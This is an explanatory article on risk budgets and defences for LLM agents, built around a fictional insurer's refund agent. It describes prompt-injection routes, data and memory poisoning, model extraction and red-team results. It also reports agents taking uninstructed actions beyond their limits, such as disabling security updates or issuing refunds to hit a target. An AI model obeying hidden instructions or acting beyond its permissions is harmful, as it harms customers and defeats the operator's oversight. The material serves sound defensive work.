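# Risk budgets and recovery planning for AI systems that cannot be fully secured

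## The security risk that remains in a defended AI system

Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has put its defences in place. All computer systems carry some of it, as do most businesses. A bank, for example, expects some card fraud to get past its checks and plans for the loss. Systems built on large language models (LLMs, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next) carry a kind that is harder to reduce, because nobody has yet found a reliable way to stop an LLM from following instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material it processes. An organisation that uses one has to decide beforehand how much loss it can bear, check whether actual losses stay below that limit, and know how to resume work after a successful attack.

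### Risk, controls and the four treatments

A threat is anyone or anything that could cause harm, such as a fraudster, a careless employee or a power cut. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the harm happen. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A control is any measure that lowers the likelihood or the severity of a harm, such as a spam filter, a backup or a rule that two people must sign off large payments.

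Inherent risk is the risk before an organisation applies any controls, and residual risk is what remains once the controls are working. Suppose a payments desk with no checks would pay a hundred false claims a year, and checks catch ninety-five of them. The inherent risk is the hundred claims and the money they would cost, and the residual risk is the five claims that still get through. Inherent risk is always somewhat hypothetical, because an organisation would not remove its checks just to measure the losses. It can try to measure residual risk, though this changes as attackers learn and suppliers change their software.

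Risk managers usually list four ways to treat a risk. An organisation can avoid the risk by staying out of the activity. It can reduce the risk with controls. It can share the risk by buying insurance or by contracting with a supplier to bear part of the loss, although payment cannot make a leaked medical file private again. Or it can accept the risk, which means that someone with the authority to do so decides to carry on and takes responsibility for the result. Most decisions combine several of these, and unless the organisation avoids the activity, it always has to accept some risk. The terms risk appetite, risk tolerance and risk budget describe how much it accepts, ranging from a broad statement (appetite) to a measured allowance (budget).

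### An insurer's agent and its parts

The example from here on is a fictional insurer that uses an AI system to handle customer mail. The system reads 200,000 emails and attachments a year, about 550 a day. It looks up customer records and issues refunds up to a limit the insurer has set. The system is an agent because it can act through tools as well as produce text. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. It did not build the model, but pays a provider that runs it as a hosted service.

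The model is only one part of the system. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent as an LLM joined to tools, outside data sources, memory and planning workflows. A security inventory also needs to include the agent's written instructions, its credentials and the platform it runs on.

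| Part | In the insurer's agent | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The LLM that processes each email and produces the next step | The provider trains and updates it; the insurer chooses which one to use |
| Instructions | The standing text on what the agent may refund and when | The insurer |
| Data sources | Incoming mail, customer records, refund rules | The insurer controls the records and rules; anyone at all can write an email |
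| Memory | Notes that the agent keeps from one case to the next | The insurer, though the content of past emails can end up in it |
| Tools | The record search and the refund function | The insurer connects them; outside suppliers may have written them |
| Credentials | The keys and passwords that open other systems to the agent | The insurer issues most of them |
| Platform | Servers, network and the harness, the software that feeds the model its input and carries out its tool calls | Split between the two, depending on what the insurer has bought |

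The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* observes that the model and the harness fail in probabilistic ways that are hard to predict, whereas tools and the execution environment suit conventional controls that behave the same way every time. Those controls also determine how far the damage spreads. The Forum is an industry body of AI developers, who have an interest in sharing security work with their customers, but the technical point holds regardless. The insurer, as the deployer, cannot repair the model, but it can decide which actions the model's output can trigger.

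The insurer also cannot count on the model staying the same. The UK government's *AI Insights* guidance on prompt risks, updated in March 2026, cautions that tests and safeguards seldom transfer fully from one model version to the next. A provider's update can therefore change the insurer's residual risk even if the insurer changes nothing.

### How attackers get in

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. An attacker with access to the system can type the text in directly. The greater worry for the insurer is the indirect form, in which the text arrives inside something the agent reads as part of its job. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to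 approve it for interview. *AI Insights* notes that attackers can also put the instructions in an image attached to an email, hoping that image processing has weaker defences.

Poisoning is a slower kind of attack. An attacker who adds corrupt material to a model's training data can bias what the model does later. Reference data is an easier target, because an attacker can alter the insurer's refund rules without access to the model's training. The Frontier Model Forum adds that an attacker can also poison the agent's memory by feeding it falsehoods, which it stores and keeps acting on long after the original email is gone.

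Thieves may want the model or the data. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model and can rehearse attacks on it in private. If a provider hosts the model, the provider is responsible for guarding the weights. The insurer is responsible for protecting the customer records, which an attacker who controls the agent can steal through the agent's legitimate access, much as a dishonest employee would.

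The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a scenario, close to the insurer's business, in which a supplier is compromised. An organisation has an agent that sorts support tickets and fetches account information. It adds a third-party scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing its privileges and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker then takes over the component. The agent checked permissions once and keeps relying on the stored answer, so the attacker can reach account-management functions that should need fresh approval for each request. Because the systems are poorly separated, the attacker can also reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The scenario is invented and doesn't show how often such attacks happen, but the mistakes in it are ordinary. A compromised tool can also run malicious code and deliver a prompt injection at the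 same time, because its output goes straight into the model's input.

Attacks that use stolen credentials take the least ingenuity. Agents identify themselves to other services with secret keys or tokens, and an organisation helps thieves when it leaves these unchanged, shares them among several agents or stores them badly. Someone with the key to the refund function can issue refunds without tricking the model. The logs record the thief's actions under the agent's usual identity, which delays discovery.

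The six agencies conclude that organisations should handle AI security inside their existing cybersecurity frameworks, because AI systems are IT systems. The Forum emphasises a class of problems that it believes those frameworks weren't designed to handle, though it still relies on them for infrastructure. The insurer needs both views, because its security team already knows what to do about a stolen key, but very little of its training covers a customer letter that contains instructions for the software processing it.

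Attacks through these routes do not always cause a loss. A hijack occurs when an agent starts to follow an attacker's instructions, whether or not harm follows. A harmful event is a hijack or other compromise that gets past all controls and causes loss. If a hidden line in an email makes the insurer's agent request a refund above the limit and the payment system refuses, the insurer has had a hijack but no harmful event.

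### Harm that nobody ordered

An agent can also do damage without an attacker. The six agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require reboots. Similarly, the insurer's agent might have a target for closing complaints and issue refunds because they close complaints fastest. In both cases, every login is genuine and every component works as built. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering a two-part revision of its incident guidance for this reason. One part would cover attacks on AI systems, and the other would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

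In October 2026 NIST and two US security agencies named such cases "SI control incidents". Their ten voluntary practices, summarised in the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, define one as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight set by the operator. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. A refund that the agent pays because of a hidden line in an email does not count, since the attacker instructed it, but a refund that the agent pays in pursuit of its own closing target could. The money is lost either way, but the insurer looks for an intruder after the first kind of refund and reviews its own instructions and permissions after the second.

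It is hard to say how often this happens in ordinary business use. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. The co-founder's personal tally puts the likely total above 80. The disclosed cases show that agents do act outside their limits and that bystanders get hurt. But they all arose while the companies were training or evaluating agents, so nobody can derive from them a yearly rate for an agent that answers insurance mail.

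"SI" stands for "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the order in full. His stated reason was that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order gives the new terms the existing statutory meaning of the old ones, so an "SI agent" in a federal document is any AI agent. The phrase is unrelated to the older use of "superintelligence" for a hypothetical machine far beyond human ability. Agencies need not rewrite earlier documents, so American guidance from May 2026 uses "AI" while guidance from October uses "SI". The order also calls for a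 proposed new legal definition within 60 days, after which the two terms may differ in meaning.

### Why prompt injection stays a residual risk

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database treats the text as data whatever it contains. In the NCSC post of 8 December 2025, David C argues that there may never be an equivalent fix for LLMs. The model receives the developer's instructions and the customer's email as a single run of text and predicts what comes next, with no separate place for commands. Developers can train a model to favour some instructions over others, mark untrusted passages or scan for known attacks. These measures all make a successful attack less likely,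 but they impose a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology does not make.

He proposes a different comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program that someone without authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he considers an LLM "inherently confusable" and says organisations should treat prompt injection as a residual risk, reducing both its likelihood and its impact. For the impact, he offers a simple worst case in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. The insurer would therefore assume that a stranger can use the customer search and the refund function directly, and ask which limits still hold. The refund limit holds if ordinary code in the payment system enforces it, but an attacker can override it if it exists only as a sentence in the model's instructions.

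The post also repeats a rule from a public exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's own. If this rule were applied strictly, an agent handling a customer's email could do only what that customer could do unaided. This would remove much of the danger, but also much of the reason for having the agent. For example, the agent could not approve a refund, because customers cannot approve their own.

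The argument is a forecast rather than a proof. David C writes that there is "a good chance" of no complete fix, and someone may yet build a model that separates commands from data. The most promising designs so far leave the model unchanged and restrict the effects it can have. CaMeL, for instance, turns the user's request into restricted code and tracks where each piece of data came from, which the Frontier Model Forum credits with deterministic guarantees. This helps anyone trying to limit damage and fits the NCSC advice, because the safety comes from the code around the model, while the model remains as easy to confuse as before.

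There is less agreement on what an organisation should do about the remaining risk. David C suggests that if a system's security cannot tolerate that risk, the system may be a poor use for an LLM, which in risk-treatment terms means avoiding the risk. Five months later the NCSC and the other five agencies took the stricter position that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never grant them broad or unrestricted access. The insurer's agent searches customer records and pays out money, which is hard to call non-sensitive even with a low refund limit. The insurer could have the agent draft refunds for staff to issue, but people would then have to check a large share of 550 items a day. If it lets the agent pay on its own, it accepts a risk that six national agencies would have it avoid, and someone at the insurer should be able to say how large that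 risk is.

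## Defences specific to AI and the attacks they let through

That risk depends partly on the model and on the defences that a provider or deployer places directly around it. These have improved quickly. In the best result developers published in 2026 on one widely used test, a single hidden instruction succeeded about twice in a thousand attempts. There is still a good argument that the success rate will not fall to zero.

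### Why some attacks will keep getting through

The argument has three premises:

1. Models do not reliably separate instructions from data, so there is always some text that will make a model follow an attacker.
2. Attackers adapt to a defence once they know about it, so a persistent attacker will eventually find such text.
3. Useful agents need to read untrusted input and to have real access, so the text can reach the model and the resulting hijack can do damage.

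If all three are true, defences at the model reduce the number of successful attacks but cannot eliminate them.

The premise about separation is solid as a claim about guarantees, for the reasons given in the NCSC post, but it is weaker than it used to be as a claim about how often models fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's flagship model resisted 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-priority instructions. But nobody can test every possible email, so a high score on a sample doesn't rule out an attack that would work.

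The insurer also has a problem that better training would not solve, because its customers' emails are full of requests. "Please send the refund to my new account" is data, but the agent is supposed to act on some such requests. Even if the model correctly identifies the origin of every word, someone has to decide which of a stranger's requests the agent may carry out.

Direct evidence shows that attackers adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks got past twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules). In December 2025 OpenAI's internal testing found a new class of injections against its browser agent, and the company responded with a retrained model and stronger safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). Developers adapt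 too, but they have to stop every attack, because an attacker needs only one to work. Anyone who can buy access to the model that the insurer uses can also test emails on it for weeks before sending one. This takes time and skill, so someone who wants one small refund may not bother. The premise is therefore true of determined attackers, and an organisation has to estimate separately how many of those it faces.

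The premise about access is true of only some agents. An agent that drafts brochures from the company's own product descriptions reads nothing written by strangers, and it can be useful without touching customer records or money. The insurer's agent needs all three kinds of access because its job is to read mail from anyone and settle complaints. An organisation can sometimes choose a different job for its agent, so that the premise no longer holds.

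Good design can remove whole classes of attack, as parameterised queries did for SQL injection. If ordinary code sends every refund to the bank account already on the customer's record, no email can redirect a refund, whatever the model outputs. But this guarantee comes from the code around the model, so it doesn't show that defences at the model are reliable. It also covers only the class of attack the designer had in mind. If a customer attaches a forged repair invoice with no instructions in it, a model that treats the invoice purely as data may still approve it. Even a complete solution to prompt injection would therefore leave some risk.

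### Training a model to resist injection

Developers train models to resist injection in much the same way as they train other behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum describes two common methods. The first is an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's instructions above the user's and the user's above text from third parties. Developers train the model to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. The second is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for secure choices during practice tasks.

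OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to write malicious instructions, and trains the model to resist them while still finishing its legitimate task. Without the requirement to finish the task, a model could resist every injection by ignoring the emails it was asked to handle. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the share that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one eighteenth of its earlier level.

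A deployer shouldn't expect the same rate from a new kind of attacker. OpenAI used the GPT-Red approach both to train the model and to test it, so the test may favour the kinds of attack the model was trained on. OpenAI reports that in a separate test, which used attacks people had devised in public contests, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases. If each attempt had succeeded independently at the internal rate of 0.21%, the figure would have been about 3%. Part of the difference may arise because the testing company selected the attacks from a larger collection. Even so, training is less effective against attacks unlike those it included, and the deployer cannot know in advance which kind it will receive.

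### Classifiers around the model

A classifier is a second, usually smaller, model that sorts material into categories such as "harmless" and "likely attack". Google's *Controls*, a catalogue of security measures for AI systems, distinguishes two kinds of checks. Input checks block hostile text before the model processes it, and output checks block unsafe results before they reach another application or a user. A deployer can install both. The provider can also inspect the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, for signs of an attack.

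Input checks work best on attacks that resemble known ones. A fraudster who suspects that the insurer scans its mail can reword the hidden instruction, translate it or spread it over several attachments. Output checks look at what the agent is about to do, so they don't depend on recognising the attacker's wording. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic now runs such a classifier on the actions of coding agents before the software carries them out. But output checks are much better at recognising unusual actions than ordinary actions taken for a bad reason, and the refund that an attacker wants may look just like the refunds that the insurer's agent issues every day.

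PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's spotlighting, which marks off untrusted passages so that the model can tell them apart from its instructions. This makes the model less likely to confuse the two, but an attack can still succeed if the model follows instructions in a marked passage.

Published figures for such safeguards vary widely. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without the company's safeguards and 0.5% with them. It also reports that attackers given 200 attempts against the older Opus 4.6, which was working through a graphical interface, succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The tests used different models and tasks, so the difference can't be attributed to the number of attempts alone. But a deployer that sees only the Opus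 4.8 figures could easily overestimate how well safeguards hold against someone who keeps trying.

Classifiers also stop legitimate work. Suppose the insurer's input check wrongly flags 1% of its 200,000 emails a year. Staff would have to read 2,000 harmless emails a year, or five or six a day, which is manageable. At 10% they would read about 55 a day, and some of the savings from the agent would disappear. The insurer can make the check less sensitive, but it will miss more attacks.

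### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

Some designs accept that an attacker may confuse the model, but they stop the confusion from leading to an action. CaMeL is the most thorough of those the Forum describes. It turns the user's request into a restricted program, and the interpreter that runs the program limits what each value may be used for, based on where the value came from.

Suppose a member of the insurer's staff asks the system to check an emailed complaint about a double payment and refund the extra amount. Before it processes the email, the system writes a program to extract the policy number, fetch the payments for that policy, compare them, and refund any duplicate to the account on file. A model with no tools extracts the policy number from the email. If the email also contains a hidden instruction to send the refund to another account, no step in the program uses it.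 The interpreter also tracks which values came from the email and can block their use as a payment destination.

This design protects the sequence of steps, but the email still supplies a value. If it gives another customer's policy number, the program will fetch that customer's payments unless a rule requires the policy to match the sender. The guarantee therefore depends on rules that someone at the insurer has to write and maintain. The design also works badly when the next step depends on what a document says. Some customers write long letters that raise three complaints and refer to an attachment, and nobody can write a safe program for such a letter without knowing roughly what it contains. The insurer would have to pass these letters to staff or allow the model more freedom.

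Microsoft's FIDES applies a related idea, information-flow control, which restricts where data can go according to its source. Researchers also published a set of simpler design patterns for agents in 2025. One has the model choose from a fixed list of actions, so an injected instruction can make it choose the wrong action but can't add a new one. Another has the agent commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted material. In a third, a model without tools reads the untrusted text, and a separate model that never sees the text uses the tools. All of these give up some of the flexibility that leads organisations to use an LLM.

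Meta's "Rule of Two", also from 2025, is a quick check that needs no special software. An agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change things or communicate with the outside world. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise. The rule is close to a warning about what practitioners cited by the Forum call the "lethal trifecta": the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication.

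The insurer's agent has all three of Meta's properties. It needs the mail to do its work and the records to check claims, so the insurer can restrict only the refunds, which the agent could draft for staff to approve. But the Forum warns that people may click through approval requests without considering them, which gives the organisation an illusion of oversight.

The insurer could instead split the work between two agents. The first would read the mail and fill in a form with a policy number, a complaint type from a fixed list and an amount. The second would use the form to check records and issue refunds. This works only if the form has no free-text fields, because a box labelled "other details" would let an injection reach the second agent. Even then, an attacker who takes over the first agent can make it report a complaint that nobody made, so the code that handles the form has to check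 the amount against actual payments.

### Poisoned data and copied models

The defences against data poisoning are screening and provenance. Screening means searching data for suspicious material and removing it before a model is trained on it or retrieves it. Provenance is a record of where data came from and who has changed it. Google assigns responsibility for screening training data to the companies that create models, so the insurer has to rely on its provider to do it. The insurer can protect its own refund rules and the agent's memory, for instance by requiring two people to approve any change to the rules and by labelling each stored note with the email that led to it.

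Screening finds poisoned text that looks odd, but it tends to miss a normal-looking false sentence such as "customers over 70 do not need to supply a receipt", which contains nothing for a scanner to recognise. A provenance record would show who added the sentence and when, which helps the insurer remove it later. However, the record doesn't establish that a sentence is true, and an employee with the right to edit the rules can add a false one whose provenance is complete and accurate.

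Model extraction means copying a model's abilities by asking it a large number of questions. It is also called distillation when the thief trains a new model on the outputs. The usual defence is a rate limit, a cap on how many requests one account can make in a given time. Suppose a copy takes a million questions and the cap is 100 a day. One account would need 27 years, but a thousand accounts would need ten days. Rate limits therefore depend on the provider noticing that many accounts belong to the same person, and a tight cap also slows honest customers who need to make many requests.

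Anthropic added another obstacle with Opus 5.5 by stopping customers from editing the model's earlier context, which the company says makes large-scale copying harder. Help Net Security reports that this applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. If a hosted model is copied, the loss is mostly the provider's. The insurer faces a smaller risk, that a thief can use the copy to rehearse attacks without anyone watching.

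### The 2025 competition on deployed agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition that gives an unusually detailed view of these attacks. Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, hosted it from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The sponsors were the UK AI Security Institute and AI developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents running 22 models.

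The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools, a policy the agent had to follow and a harmful goal for the attacker. In one, the attacker tried to get a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. Contestants could type their attack directly or hide it in material the agent would read. They didn't know which model they were attacking, but they saw at once whether an attempt had worked. Automated judges scored the attempts, and human experts could review appeals.

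More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Contestants made every model violate its policy in every kind of behaviour they targeted. Hidden instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. For forbidden actions, the category closest to an improper refund, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%.

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed in a given test, but the same results can produce very different rates. For the contest results that Zou and colleagues analysed, dividing successes by attempts gives about 3.4%. They divided by user sessions, in which a contestant could try more than once, and got 12.7%. Someone eventually broke every target behaviour, so the rate per behaviour is 100%. A rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what the testers counted as one attack, who the attackers were and how many tries they had.

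The team then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. With a single try, the attacks succeeded on between 20% and 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model. With ten tries, the success rate was close to 100% for most models. This measures how well agents resist an attacker with a library of proven attacks, which is a harder test than an untested attack.

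Attacks also carried over from one model to another, especially from models that were harder to break to easier ones. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. Some attacks were templates into which a contestant could insert almost any harmful request, and one worked on 58% of the behaviours tested on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. If the insurer had one model check the work of another from the same provider, a single email might well fool both.

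The competition doesn't show how often real fraudsters would succeed. They get slower feedback than the contestants did, and a real payment system may block what a simulated one allows. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a later competition, points out that earlier benchmarks of this kind did not require attackers to conceal the attack. Having to conceal it would make an attack harder where a person is watching the agent, but nobody watches most of the insurer's mail.

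The models tested are also old. Zou and colleagues found little connection between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, so deployers had no reason to expect newer models to be safer just because they were more capable. Resistance has improved since then, alongside training aimed specifically at injection.

### Results from 2026

Gray Swan has since built a benchmark of indirect prompt injections from its contests, and developers report results on it in their system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the results for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%. Attacks on Meta's Muse Spark succeeded within 15 attempts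 16.5% of the time, the lowest rate among other developers' models, and the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%.

OpenAI's September card gives 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, seven points higher than Anthropic's figure for Sol. OpenAI's test used 1,810 attacks from contests in the first half of 2026, and the two companies may have used different selections of attacks or different versions of the model. Astra's 8.5% is therefore not directly comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5. It is safer to compare each model with Sol in the same test. Opus 5 had a tenth of Sol's rate and Astra had a little under a third, which suggests that Opus 5 is more resistant but doesn't show precisely by how much.

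Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better in every prompt-injection test the card reports. It also states that, without production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Resisting a hidden instruction and refusing a user's malicious request are different abilities, so an organisation worried about misuse by its own staff can't rely on a good prompt-injection score.

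Smaller models need a separate check. Claude Haiku 5.5, a fast model for repetitive work, was less resistant on the Gray Swan benchmark than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). It largely matched Anthropic's leading models in other tests, where attackers adapted to it. It costs 90% less than its predecessor for requests of ordinary length, which would appeal to any company with 200,000 emails to process. Most of its remaining weakness on the Gray Swan benchmark was in graphical computer use, where a model works through a screen as a person would. The insurer's agent calls its tools directly, so the insurer might lose little by choosing Haiku, but it could confirm this only by testing the model on its own mail.

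The type of task can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, whereas a single attempt through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of zero across 129 scenarios for browser agents running Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software. Both zeros are good results, but neither proves that the true rate is zero or applies to an agent with other tools and safeguards. Although Gray Swan is an outside company, the developers publish most of these figures themselves and decide which tests to report.

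### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

Even a low rate per attempt can add up. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others. The probability that an attempt fails is 1 − *p*, and the probability that all of *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. So the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

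If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. With a 0.2% chance per attempt, it is about 18%. An attacker needs 35 attempts for a better-than-even chance at the higher rate and 347 at the lower one. Reducing the rate to a tenth therefore makes the attacker do about ten times as much work. That may be enough to send a fraudster elsewhere, although emails cost almost nothing to send.

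Real attempts are not independent, so the formula's estimates can be too high or too low. The next table compares them with published results. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for the other models come from the reports already discussed. The last column applies the formula to the rate for one attempt.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Success if independent |
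|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8, indirect injection benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, indirect injection benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The measured figure is lower in every case. The gap is small at 15 attempts, where it is partly due to rounding, and large at 100 or more. A likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attempts succeed 4% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half. The average is 2%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in about 49% of scenarios, instead of the 87% expected if every scenario had a 2% rate, because more attempts don't help in the safe half. Even if the insurer's average rate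 is low, an attacker who makes enough attempts can therefore almost always succeed with one kind of letter.

Repeated attempts are more dangerous than the formula predicts, partly because an attacker who sees why one email failed can improve the next. A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks does not measure this learning. The attacker can also look for the kind of letter that the defence is worst at stopping and send only that kind. The insurer can reduce the risk by blocking a sender after several suspicious emails, although the sender can open a new account.

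The outcomes of attacks are most strongly linked after one succeeds. If an email works once, nearly identical emails will probably work again until someone changes the model, the instructions or the checks. Most of a year's successful attacks may therefore happen in a single weekend, even if the average rate for the year is low. An attacker who finds a working email on a Friday evening could send 300 copies from different addresses before staff return on Monday, and the number of refunds that go out will depend on limits the model doesn't control.

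## Hardening the model and its platform, and combining layers

Most of those limits are ordinary security controls that organisations were using on keys, networks and software long before they had agents. They reduce what an attacker gains from fooling the model, but they don't make it harder to fool. Some also stop attacks that never involve the model.

### Restricting what a hijacked agent can do

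An attacker who hijacks the insurer's agent gains whatever access the agent has. Least privilege, the rule that every person and program gets only the access its job requires, limits that access. The agent needs to read customer records and request refunds, but not to export the customer database or change bank details. Google treats least privilege as an upper bound on an agent's permissions and recommends narrowing them further for each task. For example, the record system could let the agent open only the record that matches the email it is handling, so that a hijack exposes one customer instead of all of them. This works only if the insurer knows who sent the email, and an attacker can forge a sender's address.

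Separate credentials limit the damage from a stolen key. Suppose the insurer has a second agent that writes renewal letters, and both agents use the same key. A thief who takes the key from the renewals agent can issue refunds, and the logs will not show which agent's copy was stolen. If each agent has its own key, the thief can only write renewal letters, and the insurer can cancel that key without stopping refunds. Short lifetimes also help, because a token that expires after 15 minutes is useless to someone who finds it in last month's log. They help much less against an attacker who has hijacked the agent, because the agent keeps receiving fresh tokens for as long as it runs.

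An outbound network allowlist names the addresses a system may contact, and the network blocks everything else. This limits data theft, because the connection fails if a hidden instruction tells the agent to send customer records to an unlisted website. The attacker can still use any route the list permits. If the agent also answers customers by email, a hijacker could have it email one customer's details to another, so the insurer would need a separate check on outgoing mail.

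A sandbox is an isolated environment where a program can run without reaching the rest of the system. It limits what malicious code can affect, such as code in an attachment that exploits a flaw in the software that opens it. Many agents can also write and run code, which gives a hijacker a general-purpose tool. In the draft NIST guide *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) advise most organisations to restrict this ability, sandbox it, require approval and monitoring for it, or remove it. The insurer's agent needs only the record search and the refund function, so the insurer loses nothing by removing the agent's ability to write and run code.

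Limits on irreversible actions reduce the damage from a hijack that gets past every other defence. The insurer could cap each refund, cap the day's total and hold every payment until the next working day. Staff who find 300 copies of the same attack on Monday morning can then cancel the refunds before any money leaves. The hold also makes honest customers wait longer for their refunds. An attacker can use up the daily cap with false claims, which blocks genuine refunds even if no money is stolen.

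### Protecting keys, weights and software

Secrets management limits credential theft by keeping keys and passwords in an encrypted store that releases them only to approved programs and records each use. It matters more with an LLM because anything in the model's input can appear in its output. If the insurer wrote the refund key into the agent's instructions, an attacker could steal the key by getting the agent to repeat those instructions. The harness can prevent this by waiting until the model has written a request and then adding the key, so the key never enters the model's input.

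An organisation that stores a model needs to protect the weights from theft and tampering. Encryption and tight access rules make theft harder, but the server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder on that server may still be able to copy them. To make tampering detectable, the developer computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file has not changed since it was signed. If an attacker swaps in a version that approves every refund mentioning a certain phrase, the check fails and the platform can refuse to load it. A valid signature does not establish that the original was safe, because the developer may have unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data before signing it.

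Google assigns these duties to the companies that create models, and to their customers only if those customers store models themselves. The insurer uses a hosted model, so it can only ask the provider how it protects the weights and write the answer into the contract.

Supplier checks limit attacks through components that someone else wrote. In the Australian agencies' scenario, for instance, the insurer would ask who maintains the scheduling tool, what access it needs, how the supplier stores customers' tokens and how soon the supplier would report a breach before connecting it. The insurer would also lock the tool to one version so that updates cannot run until it has tested them. Patching, or installing suppliers' fixes, closes known flaws in the harness and its software libraries, but it won't stop the model from obeying a hidden instruction. Attackers often exploit a flaw soon after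 its fix becomes public, so waiting weeks to patch is risky.

Logs don't stop an attack, but they limit how long an attacker stays hidden. The platform should write them to a store where the agent can add entries but not edit or delete them, because otherwise a hijacker could have the agent erase the evidence. Google recommends logging an agent's actions, tool use and reasoning. The record of tool calls is the best evidence after a hijack because the harness writes it, whereas the reasoning comes from the model the attacker was steering. Logs also end up holding customer data, and sometimes keys, so they need protection too.

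### The theft of Drift's access tokens

In August 2025, attackers stole data from hundreds of companies through Drift, an AI chat assistant for company websites, without having to deceive its model. Drift belonged to the sales-software firm Salesloft. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, so that details from a chat would go directly into the right record. The connection used OAuth tokens, which let one service act inside another without a password.

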